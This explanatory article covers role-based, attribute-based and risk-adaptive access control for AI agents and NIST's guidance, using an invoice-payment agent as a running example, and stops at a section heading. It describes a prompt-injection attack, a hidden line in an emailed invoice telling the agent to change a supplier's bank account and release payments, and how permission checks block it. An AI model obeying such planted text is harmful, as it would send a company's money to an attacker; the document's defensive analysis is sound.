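# Role-based and risk-adaptive access control for AI agents, and NIST guidance on them

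## AI agents, access control and NIST

Access control determines which people and programs may use a computer system's resources and what they may do with them, such as opening a file, changing a record or moving money. Organisations built it for employees and conventional software. AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to complete a task, are a newer kind of user, and security engineers disagree about how to limit their access. Role-based access control (RBAC) assigns permissions to roles, and a user or agent gets the permissions of the role it holds. Risk-adaptive access control (RAdAC) weighs the operational need for a request against its estimated security risk at that moment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the security guidelines that most US federal agencies must follow, and since 2025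 it has been working out how to apply them to agents.

### How an agent acts

The running example from here on is an agent that a company uses to handle supplier invoices. The agent has tools to read mail, look up and edit supplier records, prepare payments, release payments and send email. Preparing a payment creates a draft in the payment system, and releasing it sends the money.

The agent works in a loop:

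1. The agent's software assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read: the developer's instructions, the user's request, a description of each tool, and whatever the agent has gathered so far.
2. The model reads the context and writes either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request to run a function with particular inputs.
3. Ordinary software outside the model picks up the tool call and runs the function.
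4. The software adds the result to the context, and the loop starts again.

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) stress in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft, that an agent may fetch tools and data for the model many times before it finishes. They exclude systems that use only a language model and its training data, and systems that only retrieve documents to inform an answer.

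For one invoice, the loop might run six times: the agent reads the mail, looks up the supplier, prepares a payment, releases it, emails a confirmation and reports back. The model only writes text. Other software treats some of that text as commands and moves the money. A check on the agent's authority therefore fits naturally between steps 2 and 3, after the model has proposed an action and before the software carries it out.

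Conventional software also has this gap between request and action, but its requests are easier to trust. A button click or a submitted form is a clear and auditable sign of what the user wants, as South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity. An agent may instead get a scanned invoice with a spoken instruction, or a long email thread with a line added at the top, and has to work out what the user wants and how much authority the user meant to hand over.

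### Why the proposal is only probable

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a context $c$, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. If the software draws tokens in proportion to those probabilities, a tool call made of the tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$ appears with probability

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i \mid c,\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

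If the developer writes "never release a payment without an approved purchase order" into $c$, the forbidden call becomes less probable, perhaps much less, but it remains possible because nothing in this product enforces a rule. Always picking the most probable token would make the agent repeatable but would not solve the problem, because every new invoice produces a new $c$ and nobody can test them all in advance.

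Engineers call a safeguard that works only with some probability a probabilistic control. Examples include the model's training, its written instructions, and any second model that screens its inputs. A deterministic control is a check that always gives the same answer for the same inputs and policy, whatever the model writes. An example is a line of code in the payment system that rejects any payment without a purchase order number. The rule may be bad or the code may have a bug, but no wording in an invoice will override the check.

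### Prompt injection

The context also contains whatever the agent has read, some of it written by outsiders. Prompt injection is text in such material that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose an attacker who has no password emails the company an invoice. The attacker has added a line in white letters on a white background, writing that the supplier has changed banks and instructing the agent to update the account number and release all outstanding payments. The line enters $c$ with the rest of the invoice and raises the probability of a call to edit the supplier's record.

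Web developers faced a similar problem decades ago with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the values separately, so the database engine never reads a value as a command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that no such fix was in sight for language models. He wrote it because he kept meeting security professionals who assumed the two problems were alike. A language model predicts the next token from the text so far, and that text has no boundary between commands and data for a defence to enforce.

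Developers can train a model to favour its instructions over anything in the data, mark the data as data, or scan for attacks. These measures make a successful injection less likely, and David C recommends some of them. He sees little value in filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword a request endlessly, or in products that promise to "stop" injection. He advises developers to assume that the model can be confused and to limit the consequences. For an agent with tools, he says the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. For the invoice agent, this means that any stranger with an email account might be able to edit supplier records and release payments.

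The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications in August 2026, and practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running. Yet it would not have made the list on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. This may be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the threat, and the ranking is not evidence for either explanation over the other. The case for limiting an agent's access depends little on which is correct, because one successful injection against an agent that can release payments could cost a company a lot of money,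 and OWASP itself advises designers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions.

### One request, from proposal to action

Access control has its own terms for the check between steps 2 and 3. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may do what it requests. A permission is approval for one kind of operation on one kind of resource, such as editing supplier records. The policy decision point is the component that decides whether to allow a request. Every request passes through the policy enforcement point, which carries out that decision.

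Suppose that Maria, a clerk in the accounts department, asks the agent to deal with this morning's invoices, and the model proposes to prepare a payment. The request then goes through these steps:

1. The agent's software sends the tool call towards the payment system, with credentials that identify the agent and show that it is working for Maria. South treats these as two separate problems of authentication: the service has to know that the agent is the software it claims to be, and it has to know which person delegated the task and what she meant to delegate.
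2. The policy enforcement point, here a gateway in front of the payment system, holds the call and verifies the credentials.
3. The gateway asks the policy decision point whether this agent, working for Maria, may prepare this payment now.
4. The policy decision point applies the company's policy and returns an answer. It may allow the call, refuse it, or allow it once a manager has approved.
5. The gateway forwards the call or blocks it, and the result goes back into the model's context. After a refusal, the model may well propose something else, and the new proposal goes through the same gate.

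The deciding component can be a separate service that many tools share. South recommends this over building authorization logic into each tool, because administrators can then keep one policy in one place. It works best inside a single organisation, where everyone trusts the same identity system. The enforcing component has to sit on every path to the resource, as in the older idea of a reference monitor. If the agent also holds the password to the payment database, it can bypass the gateway.

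An injection in the poisoned invoice can make the model propose changing the supplier's bank account, but it can't alter the policy, because the policy decision point never reads the invoice. If the agent has no permission to edit bank details, the gateway blocks the call. If the company gave the agent that permission so it could handle suppliers changing banks, the check passes and the next payment goes to the attacker.

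Much therefore depends on which permissions the agent holds. The traditional guide is least privilege, the principle that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. For a fixed program, a developer can in principle read the code and list what it needs. An agent chooses its actions as it goes, and Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege when the required actions "might not be fully predictable" at deployment. South likewise says that permissions an administrator grants in advance to a flexible agent will tend to be broader than any one task requires. The invoice agent needs to edit supplier records on perhaps a few days a year, and nobody knows beforehand which days. Much of the disagreement about agents is over whether to leave such a permission in place all year, withhold it and do that work by hand, or find some way to grant it when the need arises.

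### What NIST is and which of its documents bind

IEEE's *NIST Standards* describes NIST as a non-regulatory agency of the US Department of Commerce. It writes standards and guidelines, including the Special Publication 800 series on computer security. NIST explains on its page about the series that statutes, regulations and government-wide policies determine whether federal agencies must comply with a publication. The word "shall" in a Special Publication marks what someone must do to implement the document correctly, but it does not mean that anyone has to implement it.

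Circular A-130, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 2016, requires most federal agencies to apply NIST's Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) and Special Publications. It requires them to apply NIST's Internal Reports only where appropriate and where OMB so directs. The circular's list of publications does not include concept papers or blog posts.

| Kind of document | What it contains | Force for federal agencies |
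|---|---|---|
| Federal Information Processing Standard | Security standards that the Secretary of Commerce has approved | Binding if its applicability section makes it mandatory |
| Special Publication, 800 series | Guidelines, recommendations and technical specifications | Binding through Circular A-130, with some latitude |
| Practice guide (Special Publication, 1800 series) | Example systems built with commercial products | Within the circular's general wording, but offers examples to follow more than requirements to meet |
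| Internal Report | Research findings and background | Binding only where OMB directs |
| Concept paper | A proposed project and questions for the public | None |
| Blog post | Explanation or comment | None |

The latitude in the second row means that two agencies could apply the same guideline, arrive at different security solutions and both comply, according to a NIST page archived in 2009. OMB can also waive particular requirements of the circular if an agency asks in writing. But according to NIST's *FIPS General Information*, the current statute has no provision for waiving a mandatory FIPS.

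National security systems fall outside both series, although the officials responsible for them can approve the use of a Special Publication. Private companies may adopt or ignore NIST's documents unless a contract requires compliance, as contracts that involve sensitive government information often do. For the company with the invoice agent, then, even a "shall" is probably advice. The distinction between requirements and advice matters more than usual with agents, because much of what NIST has published on them so far is provisional. For example, the paper by Booth and colleagues is a concept paper that was open for comment until April 2026. It contains questions about agents and discusses a future practice guide, but sets no requirements for organisations to meet.

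The White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Trump signed on 29 September, requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" (AI). For now, both terms have the same statutory definition, and agencies need not change earlier documents, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. NIST has already renamed one project on agents and other AI systems (*SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, 2026). The text below still uses "AI" except in titles.

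### Four views on how to bound an agent

Supporters of fixed roles would give the invoice agent a role with a short list of permissions, as they would a new clerk, so that administrators know in advance what it can do. Supporters of risk-adaptive control argue that no list fits an agent whose actions nobody can foresee, and would weigh the need for access against the risk at each request. A third group cares most that deterministic software outside the model enforces the limits, whichever rule sets them. Others argue that some decisions depend on what a request means in context, which no rule captures, and would leave those to trained models or to people who approve the action.

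## The case for fixed roles

In most organisations, staff join and leave more often than the jobs themselves change. An administrator can list the permissions for each job once, then give a new employee the right access by assigning the matching role. Supporters of fixed roles want to manage AI agents in the same way.

### Where roles came from

The best-known US standard for secure computers in the 1980s described two kinds of access control. Under discretionary access control, a user who controls a file decides who else may use it, and they may be able to pass that access on. Under mandatory access control, the system compares the user's clearance with a label on the file, such as "secret", and users cannot change who has access. The standard grew out of military policy and was meant mainly to stop people reading classified information without clearance.

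In *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992), Ferraiolo and Kuhn, both of NIST, argued that the access controls of the time didn't suit businesses and civilian agencies. A bank teller doesn't own the account records she works on, so there is little reason to let her decide who else may use them. The bank also worries at least as much about who can change a record as about who can read it. They proposed attaching permissions to roles such as teller, loan officer or accountant. A doctor, for example, can prescribe medicine because of her role, and she can't hand that permission to a nurse.

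In their version, a role gave access to transactions, each consisting of a program and the particular data it works on. A teller who records a deposit and a supervisor who corrects an error may need the same read and write access to the same files, and only the procedure differs. This idea applies well to agents, because a tool is also a fixed procedure for working on particular data. An agent that may call "prepare payment" has far less power than an agent that can write to the payment database directly, even though the tool needs to write there.

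Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues developed the idea into a family of models in *Role-Based Access Control Models* (1996). They distinguished a role, which ties a set of users to a set of permissions, from a user group, which is usually just a set of users. Sandhu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn published a unified model in 2000. The American National Standards Institute adopted it in 2004 as INCITS 359, which was revised in 2012. NIST's archived project page, *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, cites an analysis by the research institute RTI International, which found that by 2010 most users in enterprises of 500 or more people worked under RBAC. RTI also estimated that NIST's research on roles had saved industry $1.1 billion. These figures concern employees, whose duties are more settled than those of many AI agents.

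### The formal model

The standard model has a few parts:

- $U$ is the set of users, which may include programs, $R$ the set of roles and $P$ the set of permissions.
- $UA \subseteq U \times R$ is the user assignment. The pair $(u,r)$ belongs to it if user $u$ holds role $r$.
- $PA \subseteq P \times R$ is the permission assignment. The pair $(p,r)$ belongs to it if role $r$ carries permission $p$.
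- A session is one period of use by one user, who activates some or all of her roles in it.

A user can hold many roles and a role can have many users. Roles can also form a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's hospital example, a doctor can do everything an intern can, and an intern everything a "healer" can. If $r' \preceq r$ means that $r'$ is the same role as $r$ or a role below it, then the permissions available in a session $s$ are

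$$\mathrm{perm}(s)=\{\,p \in P : (p,r') \in PA \text{ for some } r' \preceq r,\ r \in \mathrm{active}(s)\,\}$$

For an agent, a session could be a single task. An agent with one role for handling invoices and another for writing reports would activate only the invoice role when a user asks it to process invoices.

Under Ferraiolo and Kuhn's rules, a user can carry out a transaction only if she has an active role, she is authorized for that role, and the role includes the transaction. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee access, because a role sets the maximum a user can do and other checks can limit her further. In their example, a trainee supervisor holds the supervisor's role, but additional restrictions leave her with only part of its powers.

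### Separation of duty

Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. Someone who can both prepare and release payments can pay herself, so accountants have long split these tasks between different people. This practice is called separation of duty, and Ferraiolo and Kuhn used payments to illustrate it.

A static rule depends only on which roles each user holds. For a set $E$ of conflicting roles, the administrator sets a number $k \ge 2$, and no user may hold $k$ or more roles from $E$. With two conflicting roles and $k=2$, nobody can hold both. Ferraiolo and Kuhn warned that this can be too rigid for a business, since a small office may need the same person to prepare payments on some days and release them on others. They described a dynamic rule under which one person may hold both roles but may not release a payment she prepared. To apply this rule, the system needs a record of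 who prepared each payment as well as who holds which role.

The dynamic rule in the later standard is weaker because it only limits which conflicting roles a user can have active in the same session. Maria could prepare a payment in the morning, log out, and release it in a new session that afternoon. Chadwick, Xu and colleagues address this problem in *Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC*. They also point out that the static rule assumes one system controls every role a user holds. If the company's payment system and its bank's website each keep their own list of roles, an agent could prepare payments in one and release them in the other, and neither list would show a conflict.

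Even within one system, the separation is easy to undo by accident. In *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty*, Kuhn formally studied how exclusive roles can keep duties apart. Two exclusive roles do not separate duties if a third role carries both permissions. A hierarchy can create such a role. If the supervisor's role sits above the clerk's, a supervisor who can release payments inherits the permission to prepare them. The company can avoid this by putting the release permission in a separate role that inherits nothing from the clerk's.

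### What a fixed role offers with agents

A security team can review a role before the agent runs, without predicting what the model will write. For each permission, the team asks how much damage an attacker could do with it. David C's advice to assume that the model can be confused amounts to the same exercise. If the company replaces the model with a newer one, the team has to repeat any tests of how often the model follows injected instructions, but the list of permissions stays the same. The new model might find more harmful ways to use those permissions, so the team should still review the role again.

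Fixed roles also make auditing simple. If the log records the agent, the user, the active role and the tool call, an auditor can compare each action with the list of actions the role permitted that day. An action outside the list means that the enforcement software is faulty or that the agent got around it. The comparison can't show whether a permitted action was a mistake, so the auditor needs other evidence for that.

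The main advantage of fixed roles is that they limit what an agent can do, however often the model proposes forbidden actions. Suppose the model proposes to release a payment, against its instructions, once in every thousand invoices. Over 10,000 invoices, a company that relies on instructions alone should expect about ten unauthorised releases. If the agent's role doesn't include releasing payments, and the gateway works and covers every path to the payment system, the company should expect none, even if an attacker raises the rate of forbidden proposals to one in two.

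### A role for the invoice agent

The company could define an "invoice assistant" role for its agent and compare that role with Maria's role as an accounts clerk. The purchasing department might use the same agent to check invoices against supplier contracts, which Maria isn't allowed to read.

| Permission | Accounts clerk | Invoice assistant | Agent working for Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the accounts mailbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |
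| Look up supplier records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit supplier records | Yes | No | No |
| Read supplier contracts | No | Yes | No |
| Prepare payments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Release payments | No | No | No |
| Email suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column is the intersection of the two roles:

$$P_{\text{agent for Maria}} = P_{\text{clerk}} \cap P_{\text{invoice assistant}}$$

Either role alone would give the agent too much access. It could use its own role to fetch a contract for Maria that she has no right to see, or use hers to change a supplier's bank account. Assigning both roles to the agent would be worst, because RBAC adds permissions together, so the agent would get every permission marked "Yes" in the first two columns. The company has to add a check that allows an action only when both roles permit it, which the "only if" in Ferraiolo and Kuhn's rules allows. Getting the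 request to carry Maria's authority along with the agent's is a separate problem.

The gateway would now block both actions that the attacker wrote into the poisoned invoice. The agent could still prepare a payment for the wrong amount or email something it shouldn't, since both tools are on its list.

A supervisor, Daniel, releases the payments. His role conflicts with both of the others, so neither Maria nor the agent can hold it. A company that prefers the dynamic rule needs to record both the agent that prepared each payment and the person it worked for. Suppose Maria holds both roles, and the log lists only "invoice agent" as the preparer. She could have the agent prepare a payment and then release it herself, and a check that compares names would miss this because the two names differ.

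Daniel might also want an agent to release the payment. If he uses the same agent, one program handles both halves of the payment, even though two people have signed in. Using a second agent on the same model formally separates the two steps, but if it reads the same invoice, the same hidden line might mislead it too. Separation of duty works because fraudsters find it hard to recruit two people. The company gets most of that benefit only if Daniel checks the payment himself, or if the releasing agent uses the purchase order and never reads the supplier's text.

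### Permission tiers for coding agents

Coding agents read and edit a program's source files, and many can run commands on the developer's computer. Developers steer them with configuration files that they often copy between projects. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) proposes that ordinary software should check these files before anyone can install them. The system Madatha built sorts agents into five permission tiers. Agents in the lowest tier can only read. "Scribes", in the next tier, can also write, but only in folders listed in their definitions. Two further tiers, for deployment and for programming, include a shell for running commands. Agents in the highest tier coordinate the others and have no restrictions on their tools.

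When a developer installs an agent, the software compares the tools in the agent's definition with the list for its tier. If a scribe's definition includes a shell, the installation fails. The software then translates approved definitions into the formats of seven coding products.

To evaluate the system, Madatha processed 237 agent definitions without errors and then introduced violations on purpose. The system caught all 15 definitions with too many tools, all 10 tampered files, and all 20 forbidden commands or file paths. Madatha acknowledges that these tests only confirm that the detectors catch what they were built to catch, and do not show how well the system protects in real use.

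The larger gap is in enforcement after installation. Claude Code, one of the seven products, rejects calls to tools outside the declared list, but Madatha found little or no such enforcement in four of the others, including Codex and Windsurf. In those products, the tier does little to limit which tools can be called. Shell access is a further problem because a program that can run arbitrary commands can do most of what the other tools do. Madatha adds a list of blocked commands taken from past attacks, but the list misses new variants until someone adds them.

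Few developers seem to declare permissions for AI agents, even where a product offers the option. In a sample of 10,008 public code repositories, Madatha found explicit permissions in 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files (0.5%), against 33% of the files that define automated build and deployment jobs. The agent figure is shaky because it comes from a fragile text search that also produced six false matches, and organisations may set limits outside these files. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that few developers use the option.

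### Roles combined with tools for each step

A role that covers a whole job grants more access than any single step needs. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) proposes narrowing that access in two stages. First, a language model called the planner writes the full list of steps before the agent reads any outside material. An executor then carries out the steps one at a time, with only the tools each step needs. While adding up a total, for example, it has a calculator but no email tool, so it cannot follow a hidden instruction to send an email.

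The role limits what an agent can do at every step. An agent with the role "DataReader" could never write data or send messages, even if the planner mistakenly included such a step. If $P_{\text{role}}$ is the set of tools the role permits and $T_i$ is the set of tools for step $i$, the agent can use only $P_{\text{role}} \cap T_i$ at that step. The invoice agent would have access only to the mailbox while it reads the poisoned invoice. By the time it can prepare a payment, the plan already fixes which tool comes next.

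However, the plan fixes only the order of the tools. Del Rosario and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned text can still pass from one step to the next as data, for instance into an email that the plan legitimately includes. A false account number could reach "prepare payment" in the same way. Del Rosario and colleagues also recommend letting the planner revise the plan when a step fails. If the planner reads the results of earlier steps to do this, an attacker's text can influence the new plan, and the role again becomes the main limit on the agent.

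The per-step half of this design exists in CrewAI, a framework for building agents, where a developer can give each task a list of tools that overrides the agent's own longer list. CrewAI did not yet have access-control roles when Del Rosario and colleagues wrote their design guide, but they describe roles as a likely future addition. The guide includes sample code but no measurements of how well the combination resists attack.

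### Finer permissions in AC4A

More precise permissions can also narrow a role. Sharma and Grossman (2026) write in *AC4A* that an agent often gets access to all of a service or none of it, so an agent asked to add one calendar event can also delete every other event. In their system, each application arranges its resources in a tree. A calendar, for example, might be divided into years, months and days. A permission pairs a place in the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026, and a permission for a month covers every day in it.

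When the agent makes a call, AC4A works out the answer in this order:

1. It intercepts the call and passes it to a function that the application's developer has written.
2. The function returns the permissions that the call needs, such as reading July 2026.
3. AC4A subtracts from that need whatever each permission the agent holds covers.
4. If nothing is left over, the call goes ahead. Otherwise AC4A blocks it and can show the user what was missing.

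For agents that use a web browser, it applies the same permissions by covering the parts of a page that the agent is not allowed to see or click.

For the invoice company, this would allow a role that can edit a supplier's telephone number but not its bank account. However, if a developer adds a new kind of record under an existing branch of the tree, everyone with permission for that branch can use the new record at once. Sharma and Grossman consider this convenient because old permissions keep working, but it also means that a role's access can grow after its review without anyone editing the role.

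Sharma and Grossman tested AC4A in two case studies, a simple game and a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read June 2026 could not read July or add an event on 29 June. It could not book a flight until the user granted permission for that flight, and the wallet withheld the credit card. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests themselves to demonstrate the mechanism. They report no benchmark results, so it is unknown how often agents would still finish their tasks under such limits or how many permission requests users would face. They also leave open which permissions an agent should have.

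### How well a role fits an agent's work

The main objection to fixed roles is that administrators may not be able to list what an agent needs in advance. Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought roles would make least privilege easy to achieve, but their method begins by identifying the user's job. They also expected the transactions in a role to change slowly. Booth and colleagues doubt that anyone can list an agent's needs this way, as does South. An administrator who guesses too narrowly gets an agent that keeps failing, and is likely to widen the role until the complaints stop.

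Supporters of fixed roles reply that a role only has to set limits the agent must never exceed, which is easier than predicting each step. This works well for the invoice agent, since Maria can make the rare changes to supplier records by hand. It works less well for a general office assistant that books travel in the morning and edits a budget in the afternoon, since a role that covered its whole job would have to permit nearly everything. Madatha's tiers follow the same pattern, with tight limits for agents that read or write documents and loose limits for those that program or coordinate. Much of the dispute over foreseeability arises because each side has a different kind of agent in mind.

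A second objection is that roles are coarse. "Prepare payments" covers a payment of 50 dollars and one of 5 million. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's transactions partly address this, because a developer can build the restriction into the tool. A tool called "prepare payment against an approved order" could look up the order and reject any amount above its total. But every new restriction needs new code or another tool. Sharma and Grossman concede that AC4A has a version of this problem. To allow purchases only under 200 dollars, a developer would have to define "checkout" and "checkout under 200 dollars" as separate resources.

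Splitting permissions in this way increases the number of roles. Suppose that access depends on $n$ yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the supplier is an existing one, whether the payment is below a limit and whether it is the end of the month. In the worst case, every combination of conditions needs its own set of permissions and its own role, so the administrator has to maintain $2^n$ roles, or 8 for three conditions and 1,024 for ten. If each condition only adds its own permissions, $n$ roles are enough, because an agent can hold several at once. More are needed when conditions interact, as when the end of the month raises the payment limit but only for existing suppliers.

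Adding more roles can't fully solve this, because an administrator assigns roles in advance and the amount of a payment is known only when the request arrives. The system would need a rule for picking the right role for each request, and that rule would then determine whether access is granted.

### Rules over attributes

Attribute-based access control (ABAC), which NIST set out in Special Publication 800-162, makes such rules the basis of the system. Each rule tests attributes, which are recorded facts about the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances. A rule for the invoice agent might read:

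```
allow "prepare payment" if
    agent.role = "invoice assistant"
    and user.department = "accounts"
    and order.status = "approved"
    and payment.amount <= order.amount
    and supplier.days_since_bank_change >= 30
```

The last line would hold any payment to a supplier whose bank details changed within the past month, which no fixed role could express. The rule can also cover thousands of suppliers and orders without anyone creating a role for each.

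The facts have to come from somewhere the agent can't alter. If the software took the order's status from the text of the invoice, the attacker could write "approved" there. If the agent could edit the date of the last bank change, it could satisfy the final line itself. Whoever reviews an ABAC rule therefore has to check where the attributes come from and who can write to those sources.

The main drawback of ABAC is that its rules are harder to review than fixed roles. An auditor can see what the invoice assistant role permits by reading one column of a table. For the rule above, the auditor also needs to know which orders are approved and which suppliers have recently changed banks, and the answer may be different tomorrow. When several rules share $n$ yes-or-no conditions, a complete review must cover up to $2^n$ cases, the same number that made the roles unmanageable. The administrator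 doesn't have to write these cases out under ABAC, but the reviewer still has to consider them. NIST has called ABAC "easy to set up but complex to manage".

The two models can work together. NIST's page lists a 2010 article by Kuhn, Coyne and Weil on adding attributes to RBAC, and the "only if" in the 1992 rule already allowed for further conditions. The company could allow an action only if the agent's role includes it and the attribute rule permits it. An error in the attribute rule could then let through a payment that should have waited, but it could not let the agent release one, because the role doesn't include that permission. An auditor can still read the role to learn the worst that could happen. The main drawback of a fixed role remains, because a supplier's new bank details still have to wait until Maria is at her desk.

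## The case for weighing the risk of each request

Supporters of risk-adaptive access control (RAdAC) would judge each request separately, letting the invoice agent change a supplier's bank details when the need outweighs the risk. The same agent could get different answers to two requests made on the same morning.

### From military secrets to RAdAC

The idea grew out of US defence and intelligence work, where officials worried that access controls kept information from people who needed it. In December 2004, JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, reported to the Department of Defense on classifying secrets. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the panel wanted officials to start by setting a tolerable level of loss, such as a number of secret documents lost per year, rather than try to minimise risk. That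 level had to be above zero, because every operation carries some risk. Officials should then let people share more information until the risk reached that level.

The JASON panel also wanted to measure the risk of each transaction. The existing system labelled a document by the damage its disclosure could do, and the label stayed the same however someone used the document. But JASON pointed out that showing a document once on a secure screen to a person with clearance is less risky than giving that person a paper copy (quoted in The Washington Times, 2004).

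*Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, a paper for a 2009 workshop, describes how commanders in the field already shared classified information in poor security conditions when they thought an operation depended on it. The paper proposes that computers decide in a similar way, but with a better estimate of the risk, since a commander may understand the local effects of sharing a secret and miss the effects elsewhere.

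NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA) sponsored the workshop, held at NIST on 1–3 September 2009 (Sokol, *A Report on the Privilege (Access) Management Workshop*, 2010). Robert McGraw of the NSA presented RAdAC on the second day in a talk listed as "One Model" (NIST and NSA, *Privilege Management Workshop Agenda*, 2009). In his slides, *Risk Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* (2009), McGraw asked how likely a secret is to stay secret after 1,000 properly cleared people have seen it. Traditional access control can't answer this because it checks each person separately, and all 1,000 pass. As an illustration, if each person had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the secret, the chance that nobody leaked it would be $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%.

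NIST's proceedings of the workshop, an Internal Report like Sokol's, describe RAdAC as a concept that presenters introduced, and the talk did not make it a NIST requirement.

### Two definitions in NIST's glossary

NIST's glossary entry for *Risk Adaptive (Adaptable) Access Control* (RAdAC) contains two main definitions. In 2022, the Committee on National Security Systems defined it as access control whose policy "takes into account operational need, risk, and heuristics", where heuristics are lessons from earlier decisions. In NIST's Special Publication 800-95, access depends on the user's identity, the needs of the mission and the security risk between the user and the system. That risk can be judged by measures such as the strength of the user's authentication, the level of assurance of the connection and the user's physical location.

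The committee's definition includes learning from past decisions and doesn't limit who or what can make the request, so it already covers agents. SP 800-95 leaves out past decisions and describes a person signing in from a location. For an agent, at least one of its three measures, location, would need a replacement.

### How a RAdAC decision works

Sandhu attributes five core characteristics of RAdAC to McGraw's talk, and the workshop paper explains them. Operational need is how much an operation depends on the access. Traditional systems use "need to know" to deny access, but RAdAC can also grant access because the need is strong, so it has to measure need on a scale. Security risk is roughly the probability that granting access will have unintended consequences, such as a leak or a corrupted record. The system estimates this risk for each request from the person's trustworthiness, the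 protection the computers offer, the threats in their surroundings, and the information's value and access history.

Situational factors are conditions outside the request. The system might restrict access during a cyber attack on the organisation, or give troops under heavy fire information they couldn't have seen a day earlier. Heuristics let the system learn from earlier decisions, for example by raising its estimate of risk under conditions that have led to leaks. An adaptable policy sets the acceptable levels of risk, the weight of each factor, and the conditions under which need may override risk.

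The paper puts these parts together in seven steps:

1. The system estimates the risk from the people, the computers and their surroundings, and combines these into an overall figure.
2. It compares each figure with the level the policy accepts.
3. If the risk is acceptable, the policy determines whether the requester must also show a need. If not, the system grants access.
4. If the risk is too high, the policy determines whether need may override that kind of risk under present conditions. If not, the system refuses.
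5. Where need matters, the system assesses it, perhaps by asking a supervisor to confirm it.
6. It compares the need with the level the policy demands, and grants or refuses access.
7. It records the decision and the reasons for it, so that administrators can adjust the policy and the system can improve its estimates.

McGraw drew the override as a set of thresholds. If $R$ is the risk of a request and $N$ the operational need, his diagram amounts to this rule:

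$$\text{allow if}\quad
\begin{cases}
N \ge N_{\text{know}} & \text{and } R \le R_{\text{normal}},\ \text{or}\\
N \ge N_{\text{critical}} & \text{and } R_{\text{normal}} < R \le R_{\text{max}}
\end{cases}$$

The system accepts an ordinary need when the risk is normal. Above that level it requires a critical need, and above $R_{\text{max}}$ it always refuses. The workshop paper is more permissive and allows a policy under which need can outweigh any level of risk. That might suit a commander whose troops are under fire, but it suits an agent poorly because anyone can invent an urgent need, for example by writing in an invoice that the supplier will stop deliveries unless the company pays today.

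### Risk limits for attributes and roles

The workshop paper left out a formal model, and Sandhu and his co-authors supplied two. In 2011, Kandala, Sandhu and Bhamidipati, in *An Attribute Based Framework for Risk-Adaptive Access Control Models*, built RAdAC out of attributes. A session in their model is a tuple $\langle u, d, P, C\rangle$ of one user, one device, a set of purposes and a set of connections, and the purposes stand for operational need. Each attribute comes with a record of who supplied it and, where available, how far to trust it. For a request $r$ to read a classified file, their sample policy is roughly

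$$\text{permit if}\quad \mathrm{risk}(r,\mathrm{history}(r)) \le x \;\wedge\; \mathrm{clearance}(r)\ge \mathrm{classification}(r)\;\wedge\;\text{the situation allows it}$$

Here $x$ is the highest risk the policy accepts, and the system denies any request that fails a condition. The risk limit is therefore one more condition in an attribute rule, and the company could add it to its ABAC rule for invoices. Kandala and colleagues also let an authorised person override the system's decision. They note that a "user" could be an autonomous agent, but for simplicity they consider only people. They don't propose a way to calculate risk.

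Bijon, Krishnan and Sandhu, in *A Framework for Risk-Aware Role Based Access Control*, applied a risk limit to roles in 2013. They give each permission a risk value and add these up to get the risk of a role. The risk of a session is the total for its active roles, and it has to stay within a threshold $\theta(s)$ that depends on the user and the circumstances:

$$\mathrm{risk}(r)=\sum_{p:\,(p,r)\in PA}\mathrm{risk}(p),\qquad \sum_{r\in\mathrm{active}(s)}\mathrm{risk}(r)\le\theta(s)$$

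In the adaptive version, software monitors the session and lowers the threshold if it detects abnormal behaviour. The agent then loses some of its roles. Suppose the invoice role has a risk of 10, a role for editing supplier records has a risk of 30, and the threshold is 45. The agent can use both. If it suddenly edits a dozen records in a minute and the threshold drops to 20, it loses the editing role but keeps the invoice role.

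Two details need changing for agents. Bijon and colleagues let the user choose which roles to give up. If the threshold fell only to 35, a hijacked agent could drop the invoice role and keep the power to change bank accounts, so other software should make that choice. Simple addition also treats the risk of holding the permissions to prepare and release a payment as just the sum of their separate risks, but they are kept separate because holding both is more dangerous than that. Bijon and colleagues allow for better formulas, but like Kandala and colleagues they assume someone has already worked out the risk values.

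### The expected loss of a payment

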